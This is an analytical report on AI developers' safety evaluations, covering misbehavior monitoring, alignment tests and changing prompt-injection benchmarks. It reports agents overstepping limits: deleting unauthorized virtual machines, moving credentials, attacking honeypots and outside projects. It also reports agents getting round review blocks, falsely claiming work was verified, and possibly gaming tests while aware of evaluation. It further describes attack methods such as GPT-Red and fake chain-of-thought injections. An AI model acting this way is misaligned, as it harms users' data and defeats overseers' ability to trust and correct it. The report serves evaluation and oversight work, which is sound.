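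The monitor relies on a model's chain of thought, and models differ in how openly they reason. In a separate test for the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behavior easier to detect. OpenAI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean more destruction. Sol's more explicit reasoning might also explain some of its increase over GPT-5.5 in the simulation. OpenAI's monitoring of real employee use would not rule that out if it relied on the same signals.

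The bias for Astra is probably in the opposite direction, because a model that reveals less in its chain of thought would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%.

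This objection is weaker for destructive actions. A command that wipes a disk is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand, and OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor could catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. Deception and deliberate underperformance are much harder to tell from honest mistakes without that reasoning. The drop in flags is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in deletion and disabling by Astra than of a decline in deception.

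Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, doing so in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, though suspicion that did not appear in the reasoning could explain some of it.

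### Why the comparisons cannot form one series

GPT-5.5 had a severity-3 rate of 0.01% in April, and Astra had a rate of 0.063% in September. The cards do not support reading this as a sixfold increase in danger, because the measurements changed between those months. In July, OpenAI wrote that its severity levels were "similar but not directly comparable" to those of earlier cards. In September, it raised the number of misbehavior categories from 6 to 11. The recorded tasks, the simulator and the monitor also changed over this period.

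OpenAI had the same difficulty with its own forecasts. It had planned to compare its April predictions for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT with what users later experienced, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

Each comparison is still valid. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking, Sol was worse than GPT-5.5, and Astra was better than Sol. These results do not show whether Astra is better than GPT-5.5, because Astra's improvement is measured against Sol, which was worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI could find out by replaying the same tasks with all four models and one monitor. It did something similar for evaluation awareness in the GPT-6 Sol appendix, which gives figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Astra on a shared set of tasks.

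### The alignment tests in the Astra card

The Astra card adds several tests in which an agent meets an obstacle and must decide whether to respect it. OpenAI ran them without the finished product's safeguards.

One test uses Auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model checks risky commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Each run begins just after Auto-review has blocked a command. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a gap in the setup. Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort and Astra in none. In a similar test, the obstacle is a warning or an "access denied" error from the work environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

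An incident in July 2026 prompted a third test. OpenAI agents working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In ExploitGym, the agent must attack a specified target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag as a honeypot in the surrounding infrastructure, where the agent was not supposed to look. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem without cheating in 1.3% of runs.

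OpenAI also gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released three weeks after Astra, engaged about as often as Astra but carried out an unauthorized action in 11% of runs.

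OpenAI revised the card three times in September. On September 9 it explained which tests it had built after training, removed a chart that it thought confusing, and added that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On September 22 it changed five of the tests and published new results in an appendix, while the old ones stayed in the main text. On September 29 it added the appendix on dots. The card now contains two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests of the same name:

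| Test (lower is safer) | Main text | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an Auto-review refusal | 5% | 7.3% |
| Attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 59.6% |

Sol's failure rate on the Auto-review test rose by almost half in 19 days, presumably because the test had changed. On another revised test, which checks whether a model admits that its search tool is not working, the main text puts Sol's failure rate at ten times Astra's. The later appendices give 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of about 49. When the lower rate is near zero, a small change in it can change the ratio greatly, so the two percentages are more informative.

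Readers also need to know the number of runs to interpret a result of zero failures. A model with no failures in 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

The UK AI Security Institute got less reassuring results when it placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the challenge and attacked simulated open-source projects, for example by posing as a helpful contributor to slip in malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra had attacked nothing in OpenAI's honeypot test, which also tempts an agent to leave the target of a hard hacking problem, so a perfect score on one such test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another. Astra often considered that the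 institute's setting might be simulated, and the institute could not yet determine how far this affected the attacks.

Good test results are also weaker evidence when a model shows awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that Astra may be pretending to behave well to pass the tests.

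OpenAI also tries to measure "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Astra did this more than Sol in some tests and less in others. The measure depends on the model putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI acknowledges that this reasoning may not stay readable as training continues.

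### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026, after releasing an earlier edition for a limited preview. That month, users reported that Sol had deleted their files. The card describes a similar, earlier incident at OpenAI, where a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

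In another case, Sol was running a job that could not read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized it to find or move credentials. In a third case, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

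The avoidance score covers overwritten edits, so no one could have predicted the first two cases from it. In the virtual machine case, Sol had permission to delete something but picked the wrong targets, and in the credentials case it overwrote nothing. Sol's rate of destructive actions in the September workplace test, 0.0% with the confirmation policy in force, would have given no warning either. Of OpenAI's published measures, only the simulation and the monitoring of employees' sessions covered this kind of behavior in ordinary coding work.

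A customer could easily have missed the warning in OpenAI's card. The card opens with the six most important things to know. The first begins with Sol's hacking ability and mentions its greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended only in the last sentence. The advice to supervise the agent during long sessions comes many pages later. Some specialists did notice, including thezvi, who described Sol in *GPT-5.6* as overeager and too ready to override users' restrictions.

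OpenAI generally attributes such behavior to coding agents being too eager to finish and reading their instructions too permissively, treating an action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. This explanation fits the virtual machine case well, since the user had named three machines but had not said to leave the others alone. Greater persistence would make the problem worse, because a persistent agent that can't find its target may delete something else instead of giving up. The loss of the cautious prompt may also have removed a reason for the agent to stop and ask.

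The card's immediate remedy for users of Sol was supervision, and OpenAI described the underlying behavior as a major focus of research for future models. By late August, OpenAI's web edition of the card included new material on prompt injection, dated August 3, but the passage on accidental data destruction had not changed since July 9. After the deletions, it still stated that Sol "remains strong at avoiding data overwrites".

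OpenAI made more substantial changes with Astra in September. It trained the model on examples of common sense in agents' work, penalized unauthorized actions during training, and extended to customers a monitoring system it had been using internally. The system examines all of Astra's tool use and adds a layer of protection when it detects misbehavior. OpenAI describes this system as part of Astra's release, while for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna it says it applied the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card.

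Users' reports show that Sol deleted files for people outside OpenAI as well as inside it, but readers cannot use them to estimate how often this happened. People who lose their work are much more likely to post about it than people whose agents behaved normally, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks Sol completed. If customers ran ten million tasks in a week, a deletion rate of one in 10,000 would produce 1,000 incidents, and a rate ten times lower would still produce 100. Either number could lead to many forum posts. Complaints could also rise after a release because people used the agent more or had begun to trust it with riskier jobs.

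Individual reports often omit details such as the exact instruction, the reasoning setting, the system prompt and whether the user had turned off requests for approval. Without these, it is hard to tell a fault in the model from a misunderstanding or a risky setup. The reports are consistent with OpenAI's finding that Sol was worse than GPT-5.5, but they do not confirm it because they include no comparable count for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could allow a comparison by running the same monitor on customers' sessions with both models, as far as its privacy rules allow, and publishing the rates.

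### GPT-6.1 Astra and models that never get a card

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying the report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had found the same general failing in Sol, which it released with a warning. The decision suggests that internal alignment tests can now stop a release, but readers cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than Sol or whether OpenAI had raised its standard.

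Developers publish system cards for the models they release, so a model that fails its tests badly enough to be withheld has no published scores. If a developer trains several models and releases only those that pass, the published scores can improve from card to card even when the typical model it trains is no safer. This selection also makes the released models look slightly safer than they are, because some will have passed partly by luck.

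Models withheld from release can still do harm, because employees often use new models before customers do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task, and an alignment evaluation that a model like Astra must pass before employees may use it. The Astra card describes these controls in general terms. The change log, whose last entry is dated September 29, does not mention GPT-6.1 Astra, and a later model's card would normally compare that model with the last one released. Readers would then see an improvement over GPT-6 Astra without learning that a version in between had done worse.

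## OpenAI's changing tests of prompt injection

Sol's file deletions were the agent's own mistakes, with no attacker involved. OpenAI has published prompt injection scores since it released Operator in January 2025, but it has not used any single test continuously from Operator's system card to the latest one. The main tests differ in where the attack comes from, whether it adapts to the model and what counts as a success.

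| Test | What the attacker controls | Attacks | Unit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January and May 2025 | Text on a web page or in an email | 31 fixed scenarios | Scenarios in which the model obeys |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Web pages | Fixed sets | Cases the model resists |
| Connectors, until August 2026 | Data from connected services | Fixed, already known | Attacks the model resists |
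| Search and function-calling, July 2026 | Search results and other tool output | Fixed, stronger | Attacks the model resists |
| GPT-Red indirect, from August 2026 | Content from third-party tools | Adapt to the model | Single attempts |
| GPT-Red direct, from August 2026 | The user's own message | Adapt to the model | Single attempts |

OpenAI ran the Operator and ChatGPT agent tests on the model without the monitors that protect the finished product. The later cards describe their tests as measuring the model's robustness, so OpenAI presumably ran those without the product's filters too.

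### Browser agents in 2025

Prompt injections succeeded against the first Operator model in 23% of 31 test scenarios. In May 2025, OpenAI ran the same test on the version based on o3, and the rate was 20%. Few of OpenAI's comparisons are this direct, but the difference is about one scenario, which is too small to show an improvement.

OpenAI called the separate monitor, which it had not changed, the primary layer of defense. In January OpenAI had reported that this monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. The monitor caught 99% of a different set of attacks. If it also caught 99% of the attacks that got past the model, about 0.2% of all attacks would succeed, but OpenAI gave no rate for the model and monitor together.

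For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced the 31 scenarios with four new tests and began reporting the share of attacks resisted. In one test, the agent ignored 99.5% of synthetic attacks in its text browser. The other three tests used the visual browser, and OpenAI also reported Operator's scores on them.

| Visual browser test (higher is safer) | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
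| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both tests of data theft. When the attack required it to fetch the data, it failed in 33% of cases, compared with 25% for the o3 version. VentureBeat listed the three results as security improvements of 13, 3 and 9 percentage points, but those are gains over the older GPT-4o version. Compared with the o3 version, the first result improved by 6 points, and the other two worsened by 2 and 8 points.

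The table also shows how much a score depends on the test. The GPT-4o version of Operator failed 23% of the time in January's test and 18%, 25% and 42% in these three.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent other protections that these scores don't measure. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not steal data from it, and limited what the terminal could request from the internet. OpenAI explained in its card for deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, that such limits make a data leak less likely even after an injection has succeeded.

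Codex scored 98% on a separate test for coding agents in May 2025. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI used two more benchmarks, Agent JSK and PlugInject. VentureBeat criticized OpenAI for not breaking down its results by "surface", the setting where the agent encounters the attack, such as a browser or a coding tool. The GPT-5.5 card also lacks this breakdown. It gives one prompt injection score per model, for connectors, and none for browsing or coding.

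### The connector scores

In OpenAI's connector test, the attacker hides an instruction in data returned by a connected service, such as email. The agent passes if it does not follow the instruction.

| Model (higher is safer) | Connectors, April 2026 card | Connectors, July 2026 card | Search and function-calling, July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
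| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.999 | 0.897 |

In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI does not say how many attacks it ran, but if each attempt either passes or fails, a score of 0.998 requires at least 400 attempts, since one failure among fewer would round to 0.997 or less. With 400 attempts per model, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have failed once and GPT-5.5 about 15 times.

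The decline no longer appeared in June, when OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 in the preview edition of the GPT-5.6 card. The full card repeated that score in July.

OpenAI explained neither the fall nor the recovery. In the April card, it did explain an unusually low score for hateful content, which it traced to harmless translation requests. The only related text in the July card is a general note that older models' scores may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

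At least three explanations fit the numbers. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after April, in which case its customers had a more vulnerable model for a while. The April run may have been faulty, perhaps because of a grading error, and there may never have been a decline. Or OpenAI may have changed the test and rerun only the newer models, which would explain why the scores of the three older ones match to three decimal places. A company that connected GPT-5.5 to its email in April would want to know which explanation is right, and OpenAI could have told it in one sentence.

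The restated score also changes the trend. The newest model in the April card scores lower than the one before it, whereas the scores in the July card rise with each release until they reach 1.000 and stay there.

On August 6 OpenAI published connector scores for the models it was then putting into ChatGPT, tested at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.998, GPT-5.5 Instant 1.000, a May update of GPT-5.5 Instant 0.998 and the new version of Sol 1.000. OpenAI also mentioned the harder search and function-calling attacks and said that Luna matched earlier models, but its table has no scores for those attacks or for Luna. OpenAI kept the July version of Sol in Codex, so two versions with the same name were in use at once.

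### The missing score on the harder test

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a test of search and function-calling, which is how a model asks outside software to do something. The test uses stronger attacks in largely the same format, and older models did much worse on it than on the connector test. GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of the connector attacks but only 69.7% of the attacks in the new test. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate fell from 35.1% to 2.9% on the connector test, but only from 57.7% to 43.2% on the new one. Much of GPT-5.2's apparent progress may therefore have been resistance to particular known attacks.

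Sol failed 9.0% of the time on the harder test, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI put a dash in place of GPT-5.5's score, so readers cannot tell how much of this improvement came with Sol. GPT-5.5 could have failed about 10% of the time, which would mean nearly all of the improvement came in April, or 35%, which would mean it was worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking and Sol improved on it by 26 percentage points.

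GPT-5.5's score would also have helped to explain the connector result. A low score would have suggested that the April decline was real, and a high score that the April test was faulty. No other model's score could have distinguished between these explanations, and OpenAI gave no reason for omitting GPT-5.5's.

### GPT-Red

Fixed attacks become less useful as tests when developers train their models to resist them. Human red teamers can invent new attacks, but they are slow and expensive, so OpenAI began to train models to attack other models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early use of this approach on the agent in its Atlas web browser.

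OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, introduces a much stronger attacker. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the target responds and tries again. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which it and a group of defending models improve by competing. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls one thing, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and earns a reward when the defender obeys an instruction planted there. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind. It does not release the model.

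OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training. In a copy of an existing red-teaming competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

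OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. According to OpenAI, the new training did not reduce the models' general abilities or make them refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI also reported that Sol had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct injection test as its best model of four months earlier. Judging by the dates, that model was GPT-5.4, so this comparison also skips Sol's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5.

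On August 3 OpenAI added two GPT-Red tests to the GPT-5.6 card. In the indirect test, the attack arrives through a third party's tool and is meant to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. In the direct test, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those in the system prompt. The direct test departs from the usual meaning of prompt injection because the attacker is the user. In both tests GPT-Red controls a single message, and the score is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of times GPT-Red queried the model.

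TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

Roughly one in 27 of GPT-Red's attempts against Sol succeeded (3.77%), but this rate does not show how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually beat. If it made 27 attempts in every scenario and succeeded once in each, the rate would be under 4% even though every scenario had ended in a breach. The difference between GPT-5.1's 84% and Sol's 3.77% therefore does not show that attacks had almost stopped working, because the 84% counts scenarios and the 3.77% counts single attempts.

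A model with a low average attack success rate can also still be vulnerable to one kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that they work less than 10% of the time on Sol. This is a large improvement, but a rate near 10% would be about 200 times Sol's average for direct attacks.

The choice of test also affects which model looks safest. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna had the best result against GPT-Red's indirect attacks and the worst on the search and function-calling tests. One possible reason is that a less capable model sometimes tries to carry out an attacker's instructions but fails. OpenAI warns that a model can look safer because it is less capable.

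### Retiring the older tests

With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI dropped the connector test and the search and function-calling test, saying recent models had saturated both. It kept the two GPT-Red tests. Resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%.

The 96.23% is Sol's August failure rate of 3.77% subtracted from 100%, so the comparison uses a score that OpenAI had already published and did not restate. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or from about one attempt in 27 to one in 480. Failures on direct attacks fell from about 0.05% to 0.01%.

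OpenAI's reason for retiring the connector test is sound. Three models had scored 1.000, and a perfect score against old attacks may reassure customers more than it should. But the published scores do not support the same claim about search and function-calling. Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model overall, still failed 9.0% of the time, and Luna failed 10.3%. Astra may have scored close to 1.000, which would justify the decision, but OpenAI did not publish its score.

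The connector test could still have detected a decline, as it seemed to in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored below its predecessor's nearly perfect 0.998. If Astra's successor became vulnerable to an old attack, the connector test might detect it, whereas GPT-Red might not try that attack. OpenAI had already built the test and could report the result in one line of the card, so continuing to publish it would have taken little effort.

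OpenAI had handled a similar change better in July 2025. Its standard test of harmful requests had become saturated, so in the ChatGPT agent card it reported the same model's results on both the old test and a harder replacement, and announced that it would soon drop the old one. From August, the GPT-5.6 card provided a similar overlap, with results for Sol, Terra and Luna on all four tests. It supports two separate conclusions, that Sol resisted fixed attacks better than GPT-5.4 Thinking and that Astra resisted GPT-Red better than Sol. These gains cannot be added together, because the first was measured against a fixed list of attacks and the second against an opponent that adapts.

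The replacement tests may also soon stop being useful. OpenAI described the direct test as saturated one month after adding it to the GPT-5.6 card. The indirect test's score is already 99.79%, which leaves little room to measure improvement unless OpenAI trains a stronger attacker. That would make the test harder, but it would again make scores hard to compare across releases, because a lower score could mean a weaker model or a better attacker.

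### The same attacker in training and testing

OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it. The training probably made Astra more resistant to prompt injection in general, as well as to the particular kinds of attack that GPT-Red produces, but the test result cannot show how much of the improvement comes from each.

GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 was the first model to train on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, and it became highly resistant to them. This history gives some reason for concern because OpenAI says GPT-Red is especially good at attacks that use humanlike strategies, so both the training and the test may underrepresent other kinds.

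GPT-Red writes new attacks in response to what the model does, so the overlap is less serious than it would be with a fixed list of attacks, which a model could learn to recognize. For the July results, OpenAI also measured GPT-Red's success in scenarios that had been kept out of training. This shows that the model's resistance carries over to new scenarios, but not whether it would hold against a different attacker.

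OpenAI did use new attackers in the Astra card's tests of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model into giving harmful help. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data, and the attackers in the longer conversations were also new to the model. Astra did well on both, which is encouraging evidence that such training generalizes, but OpenAI describes no similar check for its internal prompt injection tests.

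Attacks from outside OpenAI therefore better show how well Astra would resist outside attackers. On a set of attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, Astra again did better than Sol, but attackers with 15 tries succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time.

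## Anthropic's prompt-injection rates and the shared Gray Swan tests

Gray Swan, which collected the attacks behind Astra's 8.5%, has built two prompt injection benchmarks that cover several developers' models. Anthropic publishes its models' results on them, along with results from tests of coding, computer use and web browsing. It usually reports how often attackers succeed in one try and in many, often with safeguards on and off. Anthropic's record is therefore more detailed than OpenAI's, but its trends are no easier to follow. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the headline rate fell from 63.0% to 2.0%, but about three-quarters of that drop came from changes in what the test counted.

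### The two Gray Swan benchmarks

Gray Swan developed the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of red teamers attacked tool-using models in an online arena, and Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. An attack succeeds if the agent reveals confidential information, pursues a competing objective, produces prohibited content such as malicious code, or takes a prohibited action such as an unauthorized payment. The score is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 100 tries.

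Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 has two ART charts. One covers only indirect attacks, which reach the agent through outside data. The other also includes jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, but called them prompt injection rates without saying which chart they came from.

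They almost certainly come from the combined chart. Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 tries on indirect attacks alone in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in between, but those corrections alone would explain the drop from 63.0% only if they removed about three-quarters of the successes. The 63.0% figure therefore greatly overstates how often a third party could hijack Opus 4.5 in these scenarios.

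Anthropic has since replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, or IPI. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use. Attackers try to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, again selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports results for 1, 10 and 15 tries.

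The headline rate fell in several steps:

| Card | Model | Test | Tries | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ART, direct and indirect attacks | 100 | 63.0% |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.5 | ART, indirect attacks, corrected grading | 100 | 16.5% |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6, without extended thinking | ART, indirect attacks, corrected grading | 100 | 14.8% |
| Jul 2026 | Opus 4.8 | IPI | 15 | 5.5% |
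| Jul 2026 | Opus 5 | IPI | 15 | 2.0% |

Of the total drop of 61 percentage points, 46.5 are the difference between two scores for the same model, Opus 4.5. The step from 14.8% to 5.5% reflects a newer model, new scenarios, and a much lower limit on attempts. Only the last step, from 5.5% to 2.0%, clearly measures an improvement in the model, because both scores come from the same test in the same card.

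The results at 15 tries cannot be converted into results at 100, because repeated tries are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try and 63.0% with 100, but independent tries would have reached 99%. Opus 5's rate at 100 tries could be close to 2.0% or several times higher.

Anthropic retired ART on the grounds that Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Opus 4.6 was not near it at 100 tries, where attackers still succeeded 14.8% of the time without extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering) and 21.7% with it. Later models may have done better. The new benchmark has more realistic scenarios and covers computer use, but Opus 5's attack success rate on it is already 2.0%, so later models have little room to show improvement.

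The change also affected who ran the test. Gray Swan ran ART and kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not train on them but also could not investigate odd results. Anthropic ran its own models on IPI, and its July card does not describe a similar separation.

### Results by surface

Gray Swan also supplies Shade, an automated attacker that improves its attacks by learning which ones work. Anthropic uses Shade to test coding and computer use, and has its own test for browsers. The results below come from Anthropic's system cards, except for the Opus 4.5 browser rates, which Anthropic published on a web page about its defenses, and the Opus 4.5 ART figures, which The Decoder reported.

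Each result gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Where Anthropic specifies the setting, results are with extended thinking unless marked with an asterisk.

| Model and date | Surface | Test | Tries per scenario | Safeguards off (attempts / scenarios) | Safeguards on (attempts / scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
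| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Tool use | ART, all attacks | 100 | 4.7% / 63.0% | not given |
| | Coding | Shade | 200 | 0.3% / 10.0% | not given |
| | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| | Browser | Anthropic's own | 100 | 8.0% / not given | 1.4% / not given |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Tool use | ART, indirect | 100 | not given / 21.7% | not given |
| | Coding | Shade | 200 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
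| | Computer use | Stronger Shade | 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| | Browser | Anthropic's own | 10 | 0.29% / 2.06% | 0.08% / 0.77%* |
| Opus 5, Jul 2026 | Tool use, coding and computer use | IPI | 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | not given |
| | Coding | Shade | 200 | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10.0% |
| | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% |
| | Browser | Anthropic's own | 10 | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% |

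For ART and IPI, the "attempts" figure is the success rate for a single try, and the "scenarios" figure is the probability of success within the full budget.

The per-attempt and per-scenario rates differ especially widely with Shade because it makes 200 tries at each scenario. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%). All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one try in 13 succeeded.

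The small number of scenarios also makes the percentages coarse. A single scenario changes the coding rate by 2.5 percentage points, since there are 40, and the computer-use rate by 7.1 points, since there are 14. On computer use, the stronger Shade attacker, given 200 tries, succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios (78.6%) against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had still improved, since the share of successful attempts fell from 28.0% to 17.8%.

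Shade's conditions favor the attacker, which practices on the test scenarios themselves and faces no penalty for failed attempts. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. But Shade's attacks may be easier to resist than attacks by people working directly against the newest model. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack earlier models in a live bug bounty and reported the results in its cards, but it was still setting up the Opus 5 bounty when it released the model.

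### Harder tests and restated scores

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every computer-use attack, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of its attacker, Shade. The new version succeeded against the same model in 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic reported results for both versions in its February card, so readers can separate improvement in the model from the change of attacker. The original attacker succeeded in 7.14% of scenarios against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, compared with 28.6% against Opus 4.5. It succeeded in none against either model with extended thinking.

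The browser test changed even more. In February, Anthropic reported that attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 2.06% of 389 scenarios with extended thinking and 2.83% without it. Two months later, its card for Claude Mythos Preview used a different set of environments. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that card, reports that attackers beat the same Opus 4.6 model in 119 of the 148 new environments (80.41%).

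The type of attacker may explain the increase. In February Anthropic used an automated attacker that wrote ten attack strings for each scenario. By July it was using attacks from professional red teamers in 129 environments, chosen so that the agent would always see the malicious text. If the April test already used human attacks, Opus 4.6 may have resisted automated attacks well but attacks by skilled people poorly.

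Anthropic has also changed how it grades the browser test. For Opus 4.5, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether attacks had worked and sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the reported 8.0% may be slightly too high. Since February, a program has checked the outcome in the test environment. Anthropic's February card gives Opus 4.5 rates of 6.40% with extended thinking and 5.06% without. The set of environments and the number of attempts allowed had also changed, so grading is only one possible reason for the lower rates.

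### What the safeguards add

Anthropic's browser products use two kinds of safeguard. Probes scan the model's input and flag text that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier checks the model's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode combines the two. If the probes missed one attack in 10, the classifier missed one in 20, and their failures were independent, one attack in 200 would get past both.

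The July card for Opus 5 compares four models with auto mode off and on. Each attacker had ten tries in each of the 129 environments, and all four models used extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts, safeguards off | Environments, safeguards off | Attempts, auto mode | Environments, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
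| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
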